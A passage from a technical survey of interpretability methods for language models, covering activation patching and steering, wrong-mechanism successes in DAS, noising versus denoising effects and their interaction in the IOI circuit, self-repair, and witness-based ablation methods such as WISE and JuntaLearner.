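| Pythia-1.4B | Pronoun | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Verb | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Pronoun | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Verb | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pronoun | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
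| Qwen2.5-7B | Verb | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Projection helps in the three larger models, but none of the detectors works reliably for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B. The figures in that row are uncertain because only 6 of its 24 set-ups had enough wrong-mechanism successes to score.

The results can also depend on the hardware. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 set-up with the same code on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853, and the score of the basic clamping test fell from 0.86 to 0.76. Because of this variation, they report averages over many set-ups.

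The experiments also show that DAS can rely heavily on a hidden pathway if one exists. When Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task with any of the three easier kinds of pathway present, the planted units supplied most of the decision margin in 81% to 100% of its successes. For verbs, where the model's own signal is stronger, the share ranged from 0.2% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. They then barred DAS from the main directions of natural variation and from the direction it had found in the unmodified model. In GPT-2, it still succeeded on 12% to 26% of pronoun examples, always mainly through the planted units. High interchange accuracy therefore can't rule out a dormant pathway of the kind Makelov and colleagues described, although the experiments don't show how often models develop such pathways in training.

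### The same test on unmodified models

To look for such pathways in ordinary models, Liu and Chen counted successful interventions with a clamping score above 1, meaning that unusual neuron activity supplied more than a typical logit difference. For full patching, mean-difference patching and unrestricted DAS, at most 0.8% of successes scored above 1 in any model and task, and none did in Qwen2.5-7B. Restricted DAS gave similar results in GPT-2 and the Pythia models. In Pythia-6.9B, none of its 2,232 successes with only one main direction of variation excluded scored above 1. The model's own signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions.

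Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With one direction excluded, 49 of the 154 restricted-DAS successes on the verb task and 10 of the 71 on the pronoun task scored above 1. All of them came from interventions at the final token and involved normally active neurons that went outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they don't know the true mechanism and because clamping can exaggerate a pathway's contribution when later layers react to the clamp.

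The low counts elsewhere are evidence against only some kinds of wrong-mechanism success. In the planted models, a score above 1 caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes through the easier pathways, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways. The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the final position, so it can miss a hidden route through attention or another position. It gives good evidence that standard interventions on these tasks rarely depend on individual neurons outside their usual range, but almost no evidence about unusual combinations of neuron values.

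### Why no prompt matches a steered activation

A stricter test of positivity is whether any prompt would produce exactly the same activation as the intervention. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steered activations almost always fail this test. Prompts are finite strings of tokens, so there are only countably many of them, and each gives a single activation at a given layer and position. The activation space is continuous, so a steering vector chosen at random has probability zero of moving one of these activations exactly onto another.

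Real steering vectors are not random, since engineers usually compute them from the model's own activations. To cover this case, the proof treats the model's weights as random. For a steered prompt and any other prompt, it defines

g(w) = ‖r′(w) − r̃(w)‖²,

where w stands for the weights, r̃ is the steered activation and r′ is the ordinary activation on the other prompt. The two match only when g(w) = 0. This function is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which g is positive, so the first possibility is false and a match has probability zero. Since there are only countably many prompts, the probability remains zero when all of them are considered.

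The proof makes several assumptions:

- The model uses smooth activation functions such as GELU or tanh.
- Training starts from weights drawn from a continuous distribution and takes a finite number of gradient steps.
- The steering vector is the difference between the average activations of two sets of at least two prompts, and those prompts vary in length and wording.
- The arithmetic is exact.

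An engineer could choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but Mishra and colleagues prove that the match would almost surely disappear at the next.

They also tested the result on versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They used an existing algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations one position at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary and keeping the one that matches. The algorithm recovered every original prompt from natural activations, but with steered activations it always failed at the first token. When they kept the closest token at each position instead of requiring a match, the algorithm usually recovered the original prompt. The steered activations were therefore closer to the original prompt's activations than to those of the alternatives, but still clearly separate from the original's. This search considers only prompts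 of the same length as the original.

An exact match is a demanding standard. A randomly chosen number between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a multiple of 0.001, yet it is never more than 0.0005 away from one. The theorem leaves open whether some prompt comes close enough to make no practical difference, which Mishra and colleagues list as future work. The theorem also doesn't cover the rounding that computers perform, although a test on a model with heavily rounded weights gave the same result. Prompts might still produce the same behaviour, because different activations can lead to the same output.

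### Pulling interventions back towards natural states

One remedy is to move each intervened state to the nearest point among or between the natural ones. In the four-input example, this moves the first B activation after the intervention to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where u₃ is zero and the answer returns to B. Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the change of answer came from divergence. But the second B activation moves to the same point, so its answer also returns to B, even though its changed answer had come through u₁, as it does for a natural A. The network classifies this point as B although it is the average of the two natural A activations. The remedy can therefore remove a genuine effect along with a spurious one.

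The counterfactual latent loss changes how DAS learns. For each swap, the researcher finds natural activations with the combination of variable values that the swap should produce, and averages them into a target h*. If ĥ is the activation after the swap, the training loss becomes

L = L_DAS + ε[½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*)],

where ε sets the weight of the new term and cos is the cosine similarity. In the Boundless DAS experiment, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange accuracy.

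Grant and colleagues also used the loss in place of the ordinary DAS loss, applying it only to the directions that carry the variables. On synthetic activations with ten classes, this reduced the distance along those directions from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% with either loss. It also improved accuracy when they trained on one group of classes and tested on another. Across 30 training runs, those with higher divergence in training tended to have lower accuracy on new classes (R² = 0.73). They acknowledge that hidden pathways may remain even when divergence is lower. The target is also an average, which can behave unlike any natural state, as in the four-input network.

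Liu and Chen tried a penalty on unusual activity in later layers. For pronouns in GPT-2, at least 98.5% of DAS successes relied mainly on the easier planted pathways without the penalty, compared with under 5% with it. The success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The results were worse when they barred DAS from the model's own main directions. DAS succeeded less often, and at least 92% of its remaining pronoun successes still relied on the planted pathways.

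### A generative model of activations

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, use a diffusion model to learn the natural distribution from one billion activations. Diffusion models are also common in image generation. During training, the model receives a mixture of a real activation h and random noise ε,

(1 − t)h + tε,

and learns to predict ε − h, the direction from the activation to the noise. Following these predictions backwards gradually turns noise into a plausible activation. To repair a steered activation, Luo and colleagues mix it with an equal share of noise and then remove the noise in 20 steps. The aim is to correct unnatural details while keeping the intended meaning.

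The Fréchet distance compares the means and covariances of two sets of vectors, and a lower value means they are closer. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the distance from real activations was 0.53 for activations generated by the largest diffusion model and 1.99 for sparse autoencoder reconstructions, compared with 0.22 between two samples of real activations. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the distances were 5.93, 6.91 and 2.60, so the diffusion model's advantage was much smaller. Even a low distance doesn't establish that generated activations follow the real distribution, because two distributions can have the same mean and covariance but different shapes.

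The repair improved steering when the goal was to make text more positive, activate autoencoder features or give a chat model a particular persona. In ratings by a language model, outputs with the repair expressed the intended concept more strongly than equally fluent outputs without it. On the sentiment task, diffusion models trained with more computing power gave better results, and the repair helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as an average activation.

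These results support using the method to control text, but fluent text doesn't show that the model used its ordinary mechanism. The diffusion model takes in only one token's activation at one layer, without the prompt, so it can return a vector that is ordinary in general but impossible for the given prompt. By the countability argument, the repaired vector will almost never exactly match an activation that any prompt produces either.

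### Steering along a curve

If natural activations lie along a curve, points on a straight line between two of them can fall outside the natural distribution. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely followed the same distribution. When the experimenters changed the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the average activations traced a curve.

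They then tried to move the model's prediction from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. Steering in a straight line towards the activations for 700 shifted the mean but also made the predicted distribution much wider. Steering along a smooth curve fitted through the averages kept the spread much closer to 100. An experimenter who measured only the mean would have missed the widening caused by straight-line steering.

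Fitting such a curve requires labelled examples in a known order, and Sarfati and colleagues acknowledge that these are harder to obtain for ordinary language than for numbers. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) instead learn the geometry from the model's outputs. They train an encoder that places two activations far apart when they lead to different output distributions, then steer along the shortest path as measured by this distance. The method needs a list of possible answers, such as the days of the week, but it doesn't require a label for each prompt or assume that the answers form a line or a circle.

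On Llama-3.1-8B, it reached the intended answer in tasks about weekdays, months, letters and ages. Its intermediate outputs were more natural than those of the alternatives for weekdays and months, but less natural for letters and ages, which have more possible answers. This measure applies only to the outputs, so a good score wouldn't rule out a hidden pathway.

### When a natural state is the wrong goal

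Some causal questions can only be answered by putting the model in an unnatural state. Suppose one direction in a model encodes that a sentence's subject is plural, another encodes that the next verb should be "are", and the two always agree on ordinary prompts. To find out which one the later layers use, an experimenter has to make them disagree. Grant and colleagues' theorem implies that swapping one without the other must sometimes create an unnatural combination. Moving that state back towards the natural distribution would make the two directions agree again and undo the experiment.

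Such an experiment measures how the model responds to a conflict that never occurs in ordinary use. It can show that the later layers are sensitive to a direction. To claim that they rely on it in normal operation, the researcher also needs evidence from those layers, such as a clamping test, and the test must detect unusual combinations as well as unusual neurons.

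## Does patching one component measure the effect that passes through it?

Even if a patched state is close to the model's normal operation, the experimenter still has to say what the result measures. In the invented example with Mary and John, putting the head's counterfactual value into the clean run lowered the logit difference by 1, but putting its clean value into the counterfactual run raised it by 2. Both experiments use the same head and prompts, and both appear to measure the effect that passes through that head.

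### Two indirect effects and the gap between them

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the results differ by an interaction. Noising gives the natural indirect effect (NIE), here 1, and denoising gives the pure indirect effect (PIE), here 2. The interaction, INT, is the difference between them:

INT = NIE − PIE = (4 − 3) − (2 − 0) = −1.

INT is the sum of the outcomes of the two ordinary runs, 4 and 0, minus the sum of the outcomes of the two patched runs, 3 and 2, which gives −1. It is negative here because the head matters less when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt. The total effect of 4 is the sum of the direct effect of 3, the PIE of 2 and the INT of −1. Epidemiologists call the same quantity mediated interaction, and *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* writes it with the same four outcomes.

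In Pearl's aspirin example, the NIE is how much of the drug's benefit would disappear if the drug stopped causing headaches, so that patients on it took only as much aspirin as they would without it. The PIE is the benefit to patients who don't receive the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

Noising and denoising can give completely different answers. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* describes a drug that activates proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither works without the other, so the PIE and the direct effect are both zero, and the whole benefit comes from the interaction. Noising would attribute all of the benefit to the proteins, while denoising would attribute none of it to them.

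Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same problem using logic gates. Suppose the outcome depends on two components, A and B, and is 1 when both have their clean values and 0 when both have their counterfactual values. Patching only A gives these results:

| How the outcome depends on A and B | NIE of A | PIE of A | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND: it needs both clean values | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR: either clean value is enough | 0 | 1 | −1 |
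| Sum: each contributes half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Noising therefore tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. Denoising also favours components near the output. In another of their examples, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Noising finds both components, but denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already includes the head's effect.

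### The path around the mediator

The interaction arises because information can bypass a component. For an attention head, the bypass consists of the residual stream and the other heads in its layer. Later layers process the sum of the head's output and the bypass non-linearly, so the effect of changing the head can depend on what the bypass carries.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, studied effects that follow only some causal paths. In their example, the drug AZT can cause pneumonia, doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics, and all three affect survival. Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia would then have to affect survival as if the patient had taken AZT, but affect antibiotic use as if the patient had not. Avin and colleagues call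 a variable in this position a recanting witness. They prove that when there is one, even experiments on every variable cannot in general identify the effect, although linear models are an exception.

Every mediator in a transformer has a recanting witness, which is the residual stream before it. In a denoising run, the head behaves as if that stream came from the clean prompt, while the bypass carries the stream from the counterfactual prompt. The impossibility result doesn't apply here because an experimenter can run the network on both prompts and combine the saved activations, whereas a researcher can't give one patient two versions of the same pneumonia. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that denoising gives exactly the path-specific effect through M, with the bypass held at its counterfactual value.

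They conclude that the PIE is the effect researchers assumed they were measuring, and that the NIE mixes it with interaction. But this depends on which prompt is the baseline, because the definition of a path-specific effect works in either direction. If the baseline is a, and only the path through M changes to a', the effect in the example is 3 − 4 = −1, which is the NIE with its sign reversed. Relabelling the prompts therefore swaps the two effects, apart from their signs, and leaves INT unchanged. A drug trial has an obvious baseline, no treatment, but a pair of sentences often doesn't. Noising and denoising certainly differ by INT, but calling one of them pure is a matter of convention.

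### When the interaction is small

Let Ψ(z) be the outcome as a function of the residual stream z just after M has written to it. Changing the prompt moves M's output by a vector δ_M and the bypass by a vector δ_B, so the streams in the four runs form the corners of a parallelogram. The PIE is the change in Ψ along one side, and the NIE is the change along the opposite side. The two can differ only if the slope of Ψ changes in between, which means that Ψ has to curve. If Ψ is smooth,

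|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × max ‖∇²Ψ(z)‖,

where ‖∇²Ψ(z)‖ is the strongest curvature in any direction at z, and the maximum is over the parallelogram.

If the stream is a single number that starts at 0, and Ψ(z) = z², δ_M = 2 and δ_B = 3, then the PIE is 2² − 0² = 4 and the NIE is 5² − 3² = 16, so INT is 12. This equals the bound of 2 × 3 × 2, because the second derivative of z² is 2 everywhere.

INT is zero if the change of prompt doesn't move the mediator or doesn't move the bypass. It is also zero if their effects add up, as they do when the later layers are linear over the parallelogram. These results hold even if Ψ isn't smooth. Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved each of six heads in GPT-2 small from its clean value to its counterfactual value, and INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

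They also ranked every attention head by its average NIE and by its average PIE. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The tasks included indirect object identification (IOI) and Greater-Than, in which the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

| Task | Counterfactual prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
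|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | Changes one word between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | Swaps the names | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than | Changes the first year to one ending in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Uses three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Uses three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | Changes the first year to one ending in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

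The rankings agree when the prompts are very similar, as the bound suggests. The low figures warrant some caution because this correlation gives equal weight to every head, including the many that have almost no effect on a task. Changes in the order of those heads lower the correlation without affecting the conclusions.

The bound may also explain a result that Vig and colleagues found surprising. In their study of gender bias, the total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, even though the model is non-linear. Their indirect effect was the PIE, so the sum leaves out INT. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the counterfactual prompts in one of the datasets changed only "she" to "he", which would keep both distances short.

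INT is also rare in models that researchers compile from known programs with Tracr. In 99 of the 129 programs in a standard collection, it was effectively zero for every mediator and input pair. Tracr gives each variable its own set of directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the effects of a mediator and its bypass are usually additive. A circuit-finding method that succeeds on these models may therefore never have been tested on an interaction.

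### The heads of the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues worked out what the heads of the IOI circuit do, so we can see which kinds of head each ranking misses. They started at the output and traced the circuit backwards with path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes. For example, it can change what a head sends directly to the logits without changing what other heads receive. They found seven types of head.

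In the clean sentence about Mary and John, the duplicate-token heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Induction heads also detect the repetition, using a mark that previous-token heads leave on the word after the first "John" to show that it follows that name. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) pick up the signal and shift the name-mover heads' attention away from "John". The signal carries both the name and its position, but the position has more influence. The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it into the answer.

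The remaining heads complicate this account. Negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, and Wang and colleagues speculate that this may help the model avoid confident mistakes. Backup name movers copy the answer when the usual name movers are missing.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using three unrelated names in the counterfactual version. The table gives one example of each type. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, with layers and heads numbered from 0.

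| Type | Number of heads | Example | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | L4H11 | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | L3H0 | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| Induction | 4 | L5H5 | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | L8H6 | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| Name mover | 3 | L9H9 | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| Backup name mover | 8 | L10H10 | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
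| Negative name mover | 2 | L10H7 | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 has the largest PIE of all 144 heads, but its INT is almost as large and has the opposite sign. It therefore ranks only 12th by NIE, below the duplicate-token head L3H0. Another name mover, L9H6, falls from second place by PIE to 142nd by NIE. Its NIE is −0.473, so ablating this head, which copies the correct answer, increases the model's preference for that answer. Four backup heads that behave like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE.

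The PIE ranking has the opposite problem. All nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads are in the top 26 by NIE, but only L5H5 is in the top 26 by PIE, in 19th place. This is because the counterfactual prompt contains neither Mary nor John, so restoring the signal that John occurred twice can't make the name movers attend to Mary. If the counterfactual prompt swaps the two names instead, the rankings almost agree, but all four induction heads then fall outside the top 26 by NIE. Agreement between noising and denoising therefore doesn't guarantee that either has found the whole mechanism.

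### Why ablating more heads can do less damage

Researchers often use the effects of single heads to decide which group of heads to ablate together, but the group's effect is not the sum of the individual effects. For two components, A and B, the loss from ablating both is

NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B),

where xINT is the cross-interaction. It is the change in A's effect once B is absent, and equally the change in B's effect once A is absent. An AND gate has an xINT of −1, because ablating either component already does all the damage. For an OR gate it is +1, because the damage appears only when both are gone. With more components, there is a separate term for every possible group of two or more. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such groups, so nobody can measure them all.

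A and B can also be large groups, which makes the calculation simpler. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced all 26 heads of the IOI circuit with their counterfactual values, the average logit difference fell by 4.75. When they replaced all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68, and the drop was smaller than for the circuit alone in 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

The cross-interaction explains the difference. Ablating only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44, and the cross-interaction between them and the circuit is −2.52. Apart from rounding,

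4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 = 3.68.

Ablating the outside heads therefore lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is present, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has been ablated. Since the normal logit difference is about 3.5, ablating all 144 heads leaves the two names with nearly equal logits, whereas ablating only the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit. The outside heads still respond to the clean prompt, but without the circuit their combined effect favors the wrong name.

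Cross-interactions between smaller groups can show how heads work together. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a previous-token, duplicate-token or induction head have a negative xINT. This fits a process in which the earlier heads detect the repetition and the S-inhibition heads pass that information on, since breaking one step makes the others less useful.

The same calculation suggests that the MLPs in layers 1 and 2 of the Greater-Than circuit partly perform the same function, which challenges earlier research that described the first few MLPs largely as a chain. The effect of ablation is 0.374 for the layer 1 MLP, 0.517 for the layer 2 MLP, and 1.107 for both together. The joint effect is 0.216 larger than the sum of the separate effects, so each MLP appears less important when the other is intact.

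### Models that compensate for damage

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. They ablated all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any others, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Path patching on the ablated model then showed that other heads had taken over the name movers' function. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training had made the model robust to missing components.

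*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. The study used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner plays. For each layer, the researchers measured how much it contributed directly to the score of the model's top answer, then replaced its output with values from other prompts and measured how far the score fell. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less than the direct contribution, although one might expect it to fall by at least that much because later layers also lose an input.

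The later layers compensated in two ways. When the experimenters ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more. Some late MLPs normally lower the score of the top answer, and they lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two mechanisms together restored about 70% of the loss. A layer that contributes 1 to the score would appear to contribute only 0.3. McGrath and colleagues warn that a component can be important even if ablating it has a small effect.

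Later work has looked at individual heads. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair across the kind of text that models train on, not only in special tasks, but it was imperfect and noisy and varied from head to head. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measures how much each later head contributes to the repair after an ablation of the name movers. If x is a head's contribution to the logit difference before the ablation and y is its contribution afterwards, its share is

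(y − x) / (the sum of y − x over all later components).

A head whose contribution rises from 0.1 to 0.6 when the total increase is 2 would be responsible for 25% of the repair.

Self-repair can make INT negative, but it can also occur when INT is zero. Suppose the later layers always cancel 70% of any change in a head's output, whatever the prompt. A head with a direct effect of 1 would then have an NIE and a PIE of 0.3, so INT would be zero. INT reveals compensation only when the compensation is stronger in one context than in the other. This matters because McGrath and colleagues found an approximately linear relation between a layer's direct effect and the compensation for its loss. At layer 23 of 32, a straight line explained 92% of the variance.

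A negative INT doesn't identify a backup head either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the three name movers and measured the backup heads again. Three of the four backup heads that behave like name movers have a negative INT, but their effects hardly changed. L10H2 has an INT of only −0.07, but its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. L11H2 has an INT of almost zero, yet it went from harming the answer (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). The negative name mover L10H7 also went from harming to helping (−1.25 to 0.27). To find out which heads take over, researchers therefore have to ablate the name movers first, and a method for general use would have to patch sets of components together.

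### Should researchers report the interaction or remove it?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report INT as a finding in its own right. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that doctors already recognise such interactions under other names. For example, acid reflux can inflame the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it causes cancer only while the reflux continues, which makes this a mediated interaction. By contrast, radiation that damages the gonads can cause infertility long after the exposure ends, which is a pure indirect effect. The distinction matters for treatment because stopping the exposure prevents the disease only if the damage is reversible.

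The medical examples are easier to interpret than attention heads because Ikram and VanderWeele assume that the exposure never prevents the mediator or the disease, and that the mediator never prevents the disease. These assumptions need not hold in a network, where negative name movers push the output away from the correct answer. In the IOI circuit, induction heads and negative name movers both have a positive INT, although induction heads improve the model's performance and negative name movers reduce it. Their cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads have opposite signs, a difference that the single-head INT doesn't show.

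The sign of INT can also depend on how the experimenter measures the outcome. In the Mary and John example, INT is −1 for the logit difference. But the four logit differences of 4, 3, 2 and 0 correspond to odds of about 54.6, 20.1, 7.4 and 1 in favour of "Mary". If the outcome is the odds,

INT = 54.6 − 20.1 − 7.4 + 1 ≈ 28.

The same four runs would therefore suggest that the rest of the model weakens the head's effect on one scale and strengthens it on the other. A researcher who treats the sign as evidence about a mechanism needs a reason to prefer one scale. One reason to prefer the logit difference is that components add to it directly, apart from the final rescaling step.

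The evidence that INT reveals the roles of heads comes mainly from one circuit, whose roles researchers already knew. Even that circuit is incomplete. Wang and colleagues tested whether it and the full model respond similarly when both lose the same heads. The results were close for random sets of heads and for whole types of head, but a search for difficult cases found sets where the circuit's logit difference and the full model's were up to 3.09 apart. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that most tasks won't have such clearly separated roles, and that researchers who measure INT still need to test combinations of components.

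INT is still worth reporting because it needs only one more patched run per component and shows when a conclusion depends on the direction of patching. An interaction near zero supports using either ranking for that pair of prompts, though it doesn't rule out linear self-repair. A large interaction means the component has no single effect independent of context. Reporting only the PIE would hide the heads that detect the repeated name. An engineer who plans to disable L9H9 in a working model should expect to lose about 0.29 of the logit difference on these prompts. The 2.575 figure is the relevant one for a researcher asking whether the head can supply the answer in another context.

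## How can effects be measured when components compensate for one another?

The effect of ablating a group of heads is not the sum of the separate effects. The obvious way to measure it is to ablate the whole group, but there are too many groups to test them all. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small can form 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, groups, and testing a billion per second would take about 7 × 10²⁶ years. Testing all 10,296 pairs is feasible, but it could easily miss compensation that involves more heads, as in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, where eight backup heads can take over from three name movers.

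*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which redundancy hides a component's effect. In overdetermination, several components act at the same time and each is sufficient alone, so removing any one of them changes nothing. In preemption, one component produces the effect and keeps another from contributing until someone removes the first. Preemption is easier to find because researchers can ablate the components they already know and see which others become important. With overdetermination, they have no obvious place to start. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated overdetermination in a large language model.

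Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turn the remedy for preemption into a ranking method. They ablate each remaining head twice, once with the name movers working and once without them, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. For the other 141 heads this takes 282 ablations. They also prove that measurements of single heads in the intact model can't always replace this comparison. Suppose a primary head P, a backup head B and an irrelevant head N all have the value 1, and the outcome is

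Y = P + (1 − P)B.

Changing B or N, by a little or a lot, leaves Y at 1. If P is first set to 0, ablating B lowers Y from 1 to 0, but ablating N still leaves Y at 1.

On the IOI task, the method ranked a documented backup head above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%. The benchmark favours the method because Wang and colleagues originally found the backup heads by ablating the name movers. The method also requires researchers to know the primary heads in advance, which they rarely do for a new behaviour.

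### Witnesses and the two stone-throwers

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, look for a way to do without that knowledge. They start from a standard example in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at the same bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. A test that removes only her throw therefore shows no effect, even though her rock broke the bottle.

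Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, solves this by holding some variables at the values they actually took. Write ST and BT for the two throws, and SH and BH for the two rocks hitting the intact bottle, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) gives the rule for Billy's rock:

BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0, and otherwise BH = 0.

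Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so BH was 0. If we hold BH at 0 and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw counts as a cause. The variable held fixed, here BH, is called a witness. Holding variables at their actual values cannot make Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock hits whether or not he throws. An earlier version of the definition also allowed variables to be held at values that never occurred, such as Billy not throwing, and it needed extra conditions to avoid counting Billy's throw as a cause.

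In a network, witnesses are components downstream of the mediator that the experimenter pins to their clean values. If M is the set of patched components and W the set of witnesses, the natural indirect effect (NIE) becomes

Y(a, M(a), W(a)) − Y(a, M(a'), W(a)).

In the example with P and B, the component that computes (1 − P)B corresponds to Billy's hit. It is 0 in the clean run. If the experimenter pins it there, ablating P lowers Y from 1 to 0. Pinning B at its clean value of 1 would not help, just as holding Billy's throw fixed does not help.

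A badly chosen witness can also hide a real effect. For example, holding Suzy's hit at 1 would make her throw irrelevant. Likewise, pinning the name movers would hide most of what the S-inhibition heads do, because those heads work mainly by redirecting the name movers' attention. Pinning also combines clean values with counterfactual ones, and Grant and colleagues' theorem implies that no prompt produces some of these combinations.

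### Averaging over sets of components

Halpern's definition requires only that some set of witnesses reveals the effect, but finding that set can mean searching exponentially many. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, replace the search with an average over randomly drawn sets. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues apply this to patching and call the result the witness-integrated set effect (WISE). Each draw splits the model's components into mediators to patch, witnesses to pin and a remainder that recomputes as usual. WISE is the expected effect over these draws,

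WISE = E[S(M, W)],

where S can be the NIE, the pure indirect effect (PIE) or a smoothed minimum of the two.

On the IOI circuit, this reverses the order of the name movers and their backups:

| Group of heads | NIE without witnesses | NIE averaged over witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The second column matches what Wang and colleagues had found about the circuit, but this is only one circuit, and the answer was known beforehand.

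Averaging can also dilute the effect being measured. Suppose one witness set in a thousand shows an effect of 1 and the rest show none. The average is then 0.001, and a sample of 500 sets has about a 61% chance of missing the effect. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case sampling may take as much computation as a full search. They prove that, under certain conditions, their score is positive exactly when there is a cause under Halpern's definition. That proof doesn't carry over directly to WISE, in which positive and negative effects can cancel. WISE also depends on the distribution used to sample witness sets, so researchers who report it need to state that distribution.

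One can score a single head by comparing sampled sets that include it with sets of the same size that don't. The sizes should match because larger sets usually do more damage whichever heads they contain. Even with matched sizes, a head with no effect can get a nonzero score. If the pool has two heads, one with an effect of 1 and one with no effect, and each set contains one head, the head with no effect scores 0 − 1 = −1. The ranking may still be useful, but the scores don't estimate the heads' effects.

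### The JuntaLearner algorithm

Sampling enough sets for every head is slow in a large model. JuntaLearner, the algorithm in *Slaying the Hydra*, learns which sets are worth testing:

1. Give every candidate head an inclusion score, starting at 0.
2. Add random noise to all the scores and select the k heads with the highest totals. Repeat this to draw several sets.
3. For each set, pin a chosen fraction of the downstream heads, picked at random, to their clean values. The fraction can be zero.
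4. Patch each set on the same batch of prompt pairs and compute the average effect.
5. Use the gradient of this average to raise the inclusion scores of heads that make the effect larger.
6. Continue with smaller sets once the top of the ranking settles, or once this set size has used its share of the steps. For GPT-2 small, k falls from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1.
7. Rank the heads by the gradients recorded during training. The top ten form the circuit of size ten, and so on.

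Selecting a head is all-or-nothing and has no useful gradient, so step 5 uses the gradient of a smooth approximation. The large sets at the start can reveal effects that appear only when several heads change together, and the small ones help distinguish the heads within a set.

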